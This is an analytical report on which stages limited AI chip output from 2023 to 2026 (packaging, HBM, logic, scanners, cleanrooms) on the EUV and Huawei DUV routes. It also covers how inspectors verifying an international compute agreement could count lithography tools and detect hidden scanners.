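When one stage limits output, its suppliers sell out while plants at other stages have spare capacity. Unfinished parts pile up in front of it, as H100 wafers did at TSMC in 2023. Customers pay in advance for more capacity, or redesign their products to need less of the scarce part. The most convincing sign is that when the stage expands, output of finished chips rises until something else runs short.

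The best public data are less direct and measure how much of the world's supply of each component goes into AI chips. A high share does not prove a shortage. If TSMC built exactly as many packaging lines as its AI customers ordered, those customers would use all of them and still have everything they wanted. Capacity may also be fully used when the share is low, because phone makers may be using the rest.

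### The EUV route to the end of 2025

These data come from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 published estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips covering 2024 and 2025. Epoch started with the number of chips each company sold and adjusted for inventory and manufacturing delays. It then multiplied by the wafers, memory and packaging that each chip needs, allowed for yield, and compared the result with an estimate of total supply. It ran this calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs to get a range for each figure.

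The shares are therefore calculated from estimates of chip sales rather than measured in factories. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. It also warns against treating the supply that the four companies did not use as idle capacity, since that remainder includes other companies' chips, stockpiles and model errors. In the last quarter of 2024 the remainder was about 38 percent of HBM supply, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect.

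When packaging was tightest, in late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share fell to 80 to 85 percent only after TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year they were using nearly all of it too. Memory ran short once packaging stopped limiting chip production, roughly as the expansion test predicts.

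Other evidence for the memory shortage doesn't depend on shares. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and customers reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix and to pay for its EUV scanners. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence of a shortage because newer chips carry more memory, with Nvidia's B300 having twice as much as its H200.

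Logic production limited output less, because the four companies used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers. TSMC's fabs were busy, but AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, without waiting for a new fab. They had less room to do this for CoWoS and HBM, which had few other customers.

Patel also counts power and data centres among the recent bottlenecks. These limited how quickly AI developers could switch chips on, but did not limit what fabs could make.

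### The EUV route in 2026

By early 2026 TSMC's logic wafers had also become scarce. Patel says that when Google asked for more, TSMC replied that its 2026 capacity was sold out and that it could add perhaps 5 to 10 percent. SemiAnalysis expected AI customers to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, according to the blog post *AI's Silicon Bottleneck* (2026). Epoch AI's 11 percent covers four companies and a wider group of wafers, so the two figures are not comparable. The 60 percent share does mean that AI chip designers have fewer phone and PC wafers left to take over.

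Memory still looks tighter. In June 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that supply would stay tight beyond 2027, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026) reports that Samsung's chief financial officer expected the shortage to deepen in 2027. Both companies profit from high prices and have some reason to tell customers to order early, but price data support their claims. Memory costs had risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025, according to China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026). In one Hong Kong shop, the price of 16 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory rose from under HK$400 to HK$1,500.

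Nvidia's plans are perhaps the best evidence that it can't buy all the HBM it wants. Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's chip roadmap, notes that Nvidia has the world's largest HBM allocation but is still cutting the memory on its next flagship, Rubin Ultra. According to early reports, that chip would have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

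Packaging remains a concern. In *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026), SemiAnalysis expected demand for advanced packaging to raise the price of substrates, the boards beneath finished packages. But substrate prices in Taiwan were still well below their 2022 peak, so substrates at least were not very scarce.

### Huawei's imported dies and memory

On the DUV route, SMIC's tools are a poor guide to how many AI chips Huawei has shipped, because so many of the parts came from abroad. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which have one logic die. In the 2025 forecast, 653,000 are 910Cs, which join two of those dies in one package.

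SMIC was struggling to increase production at the time, so Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI says a shell company, Sophgo, bought the wafers for roughly $500 million. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a lower count of over 2 million dies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging.

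If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, Huawei's shipments over the two years contained about 2 million logic dies. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei needed about 2.6 million. By Patel and colleagues' count, the TSMC dies alone could have covered this, although SMIC did supply some. An inspector who calculated a ceiling on output from SMIC's scanners would have missed the dies TSMC made outside China.

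Huawei's memory came from a stockpile too. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

They expected memory to become the limit by the end of 2025. SMIC could make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had HBM for. In 2026, with the foreign stock gone, they expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited HBM, they thought SMIC's dies would allow more than 5 million 910Cs, about seventeen times as many. In their model, HBM is therefore the limiting stage by a wide margin.

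Patel and colleagues also point out that China asked Washington to loosen its HBM controls during trade talks, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This fits their argument, though governments tend to ask for what they think they can get.

### What happened in 2026

Huawei's output did not fall. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. Huawei's earlier plans were lower. In September 2025, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cited a Bloomberg report of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die chips.

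Epoch AI based its estimate on where the memory for each chip would come from. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's total for computing power, counting each 950 as about half of an Nvidia H100.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Share of Huawei's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 43% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 39% |
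| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 14% |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 5% |

The number of chips using Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. The match is limited evidence that their prediction was accurate, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm. The prediction of total output failed for two other reasons.

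More importantly, Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, but Huawei means it for processing prompts, which needs less. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Because of this redesign, a declaration that counted via etchers and stack bonders would have missed half of Huawei's chips in 2026.

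The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks and that 80 percent of packages worked. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. In millions of stacks, that leaves

$$13 \times 0.8 - \frac{0.30 \times 4 + 0.61 \times 8}{0.8} = 2.8$$

which is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. HBM smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000. The result is fragile. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, the remaining stock would support only 150,000 chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, since it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

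Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress that in 2026 Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's alone.

Prices rose during the year, which at least confirms that buyers wanted more chips than Huawei could make. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. Huawei raised its quotes for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). But 观察者网 reports that the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, also rose by about a third from the start of the year to September. Ordinary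 memory was also getting more expensive, and Huawei may simply have charged what customers would pay. A week later, at its annual conference, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

### Whether SMIC's logic could be the limit

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres emphasize logic chips in their American Enterprise Institute report. They say China's several hundred DUV scanners can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026, and they want governments to restrict sales and servicing of these machines.

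On the number of dies, Fedasiuk and Torres agree with those who blame memory. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would contain over 2 million dies. The two sides differ mainly because Patel and colleagues ask what will limit Huawei's output next year, which is memory, while Fedasiuk and Torres ask which machines China must keep buying to make advanced chips at all. Scanners can be essential for making advanced chips even while SMIC has enough of them for next year's output. The two sides also disagree about how the dies will be used. Fedasiuk and Torres expect Huawei to package them into high-end accelerators, whereas Epoch AI estimates that most of the 950s get slower memory.

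Sources disagree about SMIC's yield. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, March 2026) argued that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre chips because their dies are much larger than a phone processor's and too many would fail. Epoch AI says Huawei makes the 950 on N+3 and had the 950PR in mass production in the same quarter. TechInsights may have been too pessimistic, or Huawei may have avoided the problem by shrinking its dies.

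The effect of die size is easy to estimate. If defects fall at random, the yield of a die with area *A* is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips and assumes that 80 percent of packages work.

| Chip | Logic dies | Dies per wafer | Yield | Wafers a month for a million chips a year |
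|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Two of 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | about 15,000 |
| Ascend 950 | Two of 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | about 4,100 |

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025. A million 950s would take about 9 percent of that capacity. If SMIC used a fifth of its advanced wafers for Huawei's AI chips, a yield of about 17 percent would be enough to make all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate.

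That makes logic unlikely to have been the main limit in 2026, but two things could change this conclusion. Only some of those 45,000 wafers can go through N+3, and none of these sources gives the number. SMIC also takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer to a finished Ascend, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, compared with around three at TSMC for similar nodes. A long production time doesn't by itself reduce yearly output, but it delays any increase and often means that wafers are waiting for an overloaded machine. An earlier Tom's Hardware article suggested that SMIC might have too few advanced immersion scanners.

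### Two routes, two different memory shortages

| Period | EUV route | DUV route |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Packaging | Logic at SMIC, until dies from TSMC filled the gap |
| 2025 | Packaging at first, then HBM | HBM, as the foreign stockpile ran down |
| 2026 | Memory, with 3-nanometre logic also sold out | HBM, partly avoided by using slower memory |

Memory limits both routes in 2026, but different tools would relieve the two shortages. Ordinary DRAM is scarce as well as HBM, because HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area for the same amount of memory. Patel expected the shortage to cut worldwide phone sales from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron seem to be short of capacity to make DRAM wafers, which depends on scanners, etchers, deposition tools and the buildings to put them in. If they lacked only via etchers and bonders, they would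 have plenty of ordinary DRAM to sell.

CXMT could process about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in September 2025, but only about 5,000 a month were going into HBM at the end of that year. Patel and colleagues say it had not installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. A count of via etchers and stack bonders would therefore probably be a better guide to China's HBM output than a count of the scanners in CXMT's fabs. Yields also affect output, and Patel and colleagues expected them to take time to improve.

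### Tools with nowhere to go

In March 2026 Patel argued that a shortage of cleanrooms, the filtered halls where the machines stand, limited the EUV route more than any tool did. Patel called cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck for fabs in both 2026 and 2027. Toolmakers could deliver more machines, but their customers had no room for them. Memory makers had lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. When prices recovered, they took another three to six months to start building, and a fab takes about two years. Patel therefore expected no significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

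Mehrotra gave a similar explanation in June, saying that new supply depended on building fabs and that construction, skilled labour and energy infrastructure were all slowing this down. Micron has bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older chips, which suggests that it needed the building more urgently than the machines inside.

However, a shortage of cleanroom space can slow a memory maker's expansion without stopping it, because the company can fit more machines into existing fabs or replace old ones. Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment in April 2026 were 68 percent higher than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis, and Taiwan's were also growing strongly. For logic in 2027, some evidence points to scanners rather than space as the limit. TSMC reportedly wants more EUV scanners that year than it is likely to get, which suggests it has plans for where to install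 them.

### Reading a tool count when tools are not the limit

A ceiling based on tools remains valid when something else limits output. If machines are waiting for a building, the ceiling is what a state could make once the building opens. For example, at Patel's 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, a country with 35 EUV scanners in use and 14 in storage has enough working scanners for 10 gigawatts of chips a year and enough in total for 14. A declaration should therefore record whether each tool is installed. This matters most in China, where CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

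While buildings limit output, measuring floor area, as Wasil and colleagues proposed, may set a tighter bound than any tool count. Construction sites are also hard to hide from satellites. Building a new fab would give inspectors about two years' notice, though buying an old one, as Micron did, would give them much less.

Low yield is harder to deal with, because it can improve without any visible change to the fab. Halving the defect rate in the earlier example would raise the yield of the 910C's dies from 18 to 42 percent, so the same machines would make more than twice as many good dies. A cautious inspector would have to base the ceiling on the yield SMIC might reach during the agreement, even if the inspector knew its current yield.

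Tools that stand idle for lack of demand are the most worrying for an agreement that caps output, because they are already installed and working. A state with such tools only has to place orders, and the first extra chips could appear within months. A state short of cleanrooms needs years to build them, and one with poor yields may never improve them.

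## How much output a lithography-only declaration leaves unmeasured

An inspector who counts scanners can misjudge a state's capacity to make AI chips in two ways. Some declared scanners print phone and PC chips, and a government could order the fab to print AI chips on them instead. Those extra AI chips are switching slack. Other scanners may be missing from the declaration, or may complete more passes than inspectors assume, and the chips they could print are hidden slack. Switching slack makes the ceiling on AI chip output loose, but hidden slack could let a state exceed the ceiling without the inspector knowing.

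### Moving phone and PC wafers to AI chips

If AI chips use a share *a* of the capacity at some stage, AI output at that stage could rise to 1/*a* times its current level if every other customer gave way. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips took about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so the scanners behind those wafers could have supported about nine times as many AI logic dies. AI chips took 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity, so those lines could have supported only about 1.2 times as many packages. An inspector who counted only the scanners in logic fabs would therefore have set a ceiling seven or eight times as high as the ceiling set by counting packaging lines.

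Other Epoch AI estimates are similar. Its *Methodology* puts the shares for 2025 alone at about 10 percent of logic, 87 percent of CoWoS and 90 percent of HBM. Another of its analyses gives 12 percent of logic and over 90 percent of the other two. Across all these figures, the multiple is between 8 and 10 for logic and between 1.1 and 1.25 for packaging. The HBM share is a share of spending, so the share of stacks could be somewhat different.

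The ninefold figure assumes that the four companies in Epoch AI's data make all the world's AI chips, but the data omit Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and others. If including them raised AI's share to 15 percent, the multiple would fall to 6.7. The figure also assumes that every leading-edge wafer takes the same amount of scanner time, which isn't true even within one generation. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the 3-nanometre process most customers adopted has far fewer EUV layers than TSMC's first version.

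A third assumption, that a fab can move its machines from one product to another, looks fairly safe within TSMC. 정 (2026) reports in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* that the company is converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3 nanometres. TSMC is also having other fabs process some layers of its 3-nanometre wafers, so inspectors would need a ceiling for the whole company as well as for each building.

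### The same calculation for 2026

Chipmakers have less room than in 2025 to switch wafers from other products to AI. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027. Switching all the remaining wafers to AI would therefore multiply AI output by 1.7 in 2026 but only 1.2 in 2027. These shares include the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers, so the multiples for AI chips alone would be higher.

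These figures cover only one chip generation, but a count of EUV scanners would also include the machines that print 5-nanometre wafers. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, and 정 expects 180,000 by the end of the year. That suggests about 1.9 million wafers in 2026, about 1.15 million of them for AI. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to another 2.4 million wafers in the 5-nanometre family.

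If 5-nanometre output stayed the same in 2026 and AI used 400,000 to 800,000 of those wafers, AI would use 36 to 45 percent of the two generations' combined output. The scanners could then support 2.2 to 2.8 times as many AI dies. Including 2-nanometre wafers would probably raise the multiple slightly, since SemiAnalysis expects Apple alone to take 48 percent of them.

TSMC already reallocates wafers between customers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all still short in September 2026, and that Amazon's chip design unit had won a larger share of the 3-nanometre wafers. Falling phone sales could release more wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 phone wafers at 3 nanometres to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or about six per wafer.

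Packaging could probably absorb a shift of that size. If a CoWoS wafer holds 13 to 23 Rubin packages, the earlier range for large interposers, 700,000 chips would need 30,000 to 54,000 CoWoS wafers. TSMC should be able to process about a million in 2026, based on Epoch AI's year-end capacity figures. But there would not be enough capacity if every non-AI wafer at 3 nanometres went to Rubin chips, because packaging them would take 20 to 40 percent of that million and AI chips already use more than 80 percent. HBM would probably run out sooner, since the four companies used 97 percent of it in the last quarter of 2025.

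A state would therefore have to add packaging and memory capacity before it could use much of its switching slack. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025. At that rate, packaging capacity would take almost four years to catch up with the ninefold logic ceiling. A government preparing to break an agreement could buy packaging tools faster than that, and inspectors who had only a list of scanners wouldn't see the purchases.

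### Ninety immersion scanners and Huawei's target

The gap on the DUV route is much larger. In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres start from the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024 and assume that Chinese companies bought 70 percent of them, or about 90. They put each scanner's theoretical limit at 2.4 million passes a year, based on running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour. At that rate, the 90 scanners could make 216 million passes a year.

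Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that this is enough for several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. An inspector would need three more numbers to compare that estimate with Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026.

The number of lithography passes per wafer is the hardest figure to estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres say that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that a fab without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them. A wafer therefore needs about 80 passes if that count already includes the repeats, or between 92 and 116 if it doesn't. An estimate of 100 is reasonable, but it assumes that the fab uses immersion scanners for every layer. Simpler scanners can print the coarse layers, and the 34 patterning steps that Tom's Hardware gives for a 7-nanometre chip may be closer to the number that need immersion. Ahmad and Wagner also found that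 SMIC's newest process needs much more multipatterning than TSMC's comparable one, so one figure will not suit every fab.

For dies, a wafer holds about 80 of the large ones in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Sam Wang, a consultant quoted by LaPedus in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, estimates yields of 25 to 46 percent for three Huawei chips on a 7-nanometre-class process, ranging from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. The lowest figure presumably belongs to the largest chip. A 25 percent yield gives 20 good dies per wafer, so the ceiling is

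$$\frac{216 \text{ million}}{100} \times 20 \approx 43 \text{ million dies}$$

or 27 times Huawei's target. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row, which keeps the slower scanners from the row above.

| Assumption | Ceiling in dies | Multiple of Huawei's target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes per wafer, 20 good dies, scanners never stop | 43 million | 27 |
| 34 immersion passes per wafer | 127 million | 79 |
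| 116 immersion passes per wafer | 37 million | 23 |
| Ascend 950 dies (143 per wafer, 25 percent yield) | 77 million | 48 |
| 15 percent yield, Wang's lowest figure for a 5-nanometre-class process | 26 million | 16 |
| Scanners complete 31 percent of their theoretical passes | 13 million | 8 |
| The same, with three-quarters of scanner time on mature chips | 3.3 million | 2 |

The 31 percent comes from EUV scanners, whose real output, by Patel's figure, is about 31 percent of what ASML's rated speed implies. Applying it to immersion scanners is only a guess, because they may do better. At 31 percent of rated speed, each immersion scanner would complete about 737,000 passes a year, and 11 of the 90 could print all 1.6 million dies.

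Downtime and mature-chip production both reduce the number of AI dies, but inspectors should treat them differently. They can subtract repair time if they have good evidence of it, because a scanner under repair cannot print anything. But a scanner printing chips for cars could switch to AI dies if the fab had enough etch and deposition tools. The last row of the table is therefore closer to a forecast of output than to an upper limit.

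Patel and colleagues' estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC gives a similar result. That many wafers would yield about 11 million good dies of the larger size a year, nearly seven times Huawei's target. The 90 scanners are only one year's purchases out of a Chinese fleet of several hundred, so a ceiling for the whole fleet would be several times higher again, which would be correct but too high to constrain almost anyone.

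### Scanners that are not on the list

Unmeasured capacity on the DUV route could come from machines already in China. Less advanced immersion scanners are off-limits only to certain Chinese companies, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). Restricted fabs can still use machines they bought before the rules, or illegally obtain others from companies the rules do not cover. A Chinese-made scanner, such as the Yuliangsheng machine SMIC is testing, would not appear in ASML's ledger. China also reportedly has a prototype EUV scanner, though CNAS does not expect it to be commercially viable before 2030.

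On this route, a single missing machine running 737,000 passes a year could print about 7,400 wafers, or 147,000 good Ascend 910C dies. That is 9 percent of Huawei's target for 2026.

Upgrades that speed up a declared scanner are a bigger risk than hidden extra working hours. Advanced fabs cost $20 billion to $40 billion or more over their first ten years, and their owners already run them around the clock to recover the money (Keith, Anvar and Arturo, 2024), which leaves less room to add hours.

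Maintenance may help expose a missing ASML machine. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML must service its immersion scanners about every six months, and who thinks China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year without that servicing. A state with a hidden scanner would have to either let ASML's engineers see it or accept falling output. A Chinese-made scanner would not need ASML's engineers, but China would have to maintain it alone.

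### Using other tools to check the scanner count

Inspectors could also compare the declared scanners with the machines around them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspections could reveal undeclared production through discrepancies between a fab's real and declared capacity. They also warn that inspectors may need highly specialised expertise. For each tool class *i*, the number of wafers a fab could process in a year is

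$$W_i = \frac{N_i \times P_i}{q_i}$$

where *N* and *P* are the number of tools and the yearly passes per tool, as before, and *q* is the number of passes each wafer needs. These figures should be roughly similar within one fab, because a company has little reason to buy etch tools for 150,000 wafers if its scanners can print only 100,000.

An imaginary fab has 20 scanners that each perform 700,000 passes a year. A wafer needs 100 passes, so the scanners can handle 140,000 wafers a year. The fab also has 308 etch chambers that can each perform 100,000 etches a year. At 200 etches per wafer, the chambers can handle 154,000 wafers, 1.10 times as many as the scanners. If the fab declares only 15 scanners, its apparent scanner capacity drops to 105,000 wafers and the ratio of etch to scanner capacity rises to 1.47.

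Whether a ratio of 1.47 is suspicious depends on how much the ratio varies between honest fabs. Suppose honest fabs average 1.10, and inspectors investigate any fab whose ratio is more than two standard deviations above that. The table shows their chance of investigating the fab if the standard deviation is 10 or 30 percent of the average, assuming the ratios follow a normal distribution.

| Scanners hidden, out of 20 | Average apparent ratio | Chance with 10 percent variation | Chance with 30 percent variation |
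|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.16 | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 21% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.47 | 84% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.20 | over 99% | 75% |

Ordinary variation would usually conceal one or two missing scanners but not ten. If the standard deviation is a share *s* of the average, inspectors have an even chance of noticing when the fab hides a share

$$f = \frac{2s}{1 + 2s}$$

of its scanners. This detection limit is 17 percent when variation is 10 percent, and 38 percent when variation is 30 percent. Even in the better case, inspectors would miss three hidden scanners out of 20 more often than not. By the earlier figures, those three could print about 440,000 good dies a year.

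Inspectors could lower the limit by investigating smaller discrepancies, but they would accuse honest fabs more often. Some discrepancies have innocent causes, such as a switch from repeated printing to spacer patterning, so the comparison works only between fabs that use similar processes.

The machines that coat and develop the resist would make a better comparison than etchers. Fabs usually connect one to each advanced scanner, so a coating machine with no scanner beside it would need explaining. A state could defeat all these comparisons by hiding a complete production line, because the ratios between the remaining tools would look normal. The hidden line would still use wafers and chemicals, so the purchase monitoring that Baker suggests might reveal it.

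### How much real fabs differ

Public data on tools per wafer are scarce and old. One simulation model of a 1990s logic fab needed 168 main processing tools to start 20,000 wafers a month, or about eight tools for every thousand wafers started per month. The model represents a single idealised fab, so it doesn't show how much the ratio varies between fabs, and it assumes smaller wafers than today's.

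The best evidence on how much productivity varies between fabs comes from *Benchmarking semiconductor manufacturing* (1996), for which Leachman and Hodges visited fabs in the United States, Asia and Europe. The 16 fabs in their sample had very similar equipment, processes and products, but important measures of productivity varied by a factor of three to five.

In a sample of 16, the highest and lowest values are typically about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A highest value three to five times the lowest therefore implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 to 45 percent on a logarithmic scale. If the ratio of etch to scanner capacity varied that much, the detection limit would be 38 to 47 percent, and a fab would have a good chance of hiding more than a third of its scanners.

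But the ratio probably varies less than overall productivity, because a well-run fab gets more out of both its scanners and its etch tools. Modern fabs may also be more alike than those of the 1990s, although Keith and colleagues still describe variability as a key challenge. Fabs using the same process may be able to achieve the 10 percent in the example, but none of these sources measures it.

### Stocks and what a fab trial would measure

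Even a perfect count of tools would miss the dies and chips that a state already had when the agreement began. Huawei's store of TSMC dies is one example. Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Those chips had already passed through scanners and packaging lines, so no limit on the next year's production would affect them. On the first day, states would have to separately declare their stocks, including HBM and half-finished packages.

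*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible and estimates that it could be ready in less than a year. Inspections would combine human inspectors with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. A trial in a few cooperating fabs could supply the numbers these inspections would need.

Inspectors would have to record how many passes each tool completes over several months that include repairs, idle time and repeated work. They would also need the passes per wafer and the yield for each major product, which a fab might agree to reveal only to a neutral body. To test how easily a fab could switch to AI chips, it could convert one line from phone chips while inspectors recorded how long the change took and which extra tools the fab had to buy or borrow.

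Inspectors would need measurements from several fabs with similar processes to estimate normal variation. If they measured a standard deviation of 10 percent across ten fabs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 7 to 18 percent, and the detection limit would be between 12 and 27 percent. The world has fewer than 20 cutting-edge AI chip fabs, so a much larger sample may not exist. Repeated measurements at the same fab would help, because inspectors could compare it with its own past instead of with other companies' fabs.

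The trial should also include a blind test. Managers would give one inspection team a list with some scanners left off and another team a complete list, without telling either team which list it had.

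## Whether the limiting tool changes faster than a declaration can be revised

On the EUV route, the main shortage moved from packaging to memory within about a year. A tool list in an agreement would probably stay in force much longer, so negotiators need to estimate where the next shortage will be and how often the list would have to change.

### Forecasts to 2030

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected memory to stay in short supply through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Logic supply should tighten because Nvidia's Rubin and other new designs are moving to 3 nanometres, where AI chips will take a larger share of the wafers. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect the memory shortage to worsen before it eases, with DRAM supply falling short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and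 by roughly 10 to 15 percent in 2027. They think the shortage could last through 2028.

Patel expects EUV scanners to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Companies could relieve the earlier shortages of packaging, power and data centres fairly quickly (Amazon has built a data centre in eight months). But a fab takes two to three years to build, and scanner production depends on suppliers that cannot easily expand. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people, all highly specialised, work on the optics at Carl Zeiss. Many suppliers also planned for much less growth than AI companies want.

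Patel adds that chipmakers can no longer relieve a shortage by taking capacity from phones and PCs. That was an exaggeration in March 2026, but it would be nearly true in 2027 if Chiam and colleagues' forecast of AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers is correct.

New memory fabs will ease the memory shortage, but they will also add to demand for EUV scanners and make them scarcer for other buyers. Wang and colleagues forecast that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will together add capacity for 105,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026, 200,000 in 2027 and 315,000 in 2028. Patel's figures imply about five EUV passes per DRAM wafer. At that rate, the new capacity would need about 11 scanners in 2026, 20 in 2027 and 32 in 2028, not counting any that memory makers buy to modernise existing lines. The 2028 figure is 29 percent of the 110 scanners ASML may make that year, up from 16 percent in 2026.

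### How ASML's plans compare with Patel's forecast

In March 2026, Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV scanners that year, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. ASML's April plan was similar, with 60 in 2026 and capacity for 80 in 2027, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Its July plan, which included a possible 110 scanners in 2028, went well beyond both, and nearly all EUV capacity through 2027 was already booked, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030.

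Patel's figure for 2030 therefore looks too low. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML can make the increases planned for 2027 and 2028 without new cleanrooms. Larger increases after that may depend on the second Eindhoven campus, which ASML began building in September.

However, a ceiling on chip output depends on all the scanners in use, and one year's scanner production is a small part of that total. The table starts from 275 scanners, the middle of Patel's range for early 2026, and uses Patel's figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt. Like Patel's calculation, it assumes that every scanner is used to make AI chips.

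| Path | Scanners made in 2030 | Total by the end of 2030 | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's March forecast | 100 | 710 | about 205 |
| ASML's July plan, then no growth after 2028 | 110 | 755 | about 215 |
| Growth of 30 percent every year | 186 | 860 | about 245 |
| The same, with scanners made from 2028 on 13 percent faster | 186 | 860 | about 265 |

Even if ASML nearly tripled its yearly output, the ceiling in 2030 would be only about 30 percent higher than under Patel's forecast. The 13 percent in the last row comes from a new model due in 2027. In an October interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), chief financial officer Roger Dassen said the model would process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 today, and that ASML would ship only small quantities in the first year.

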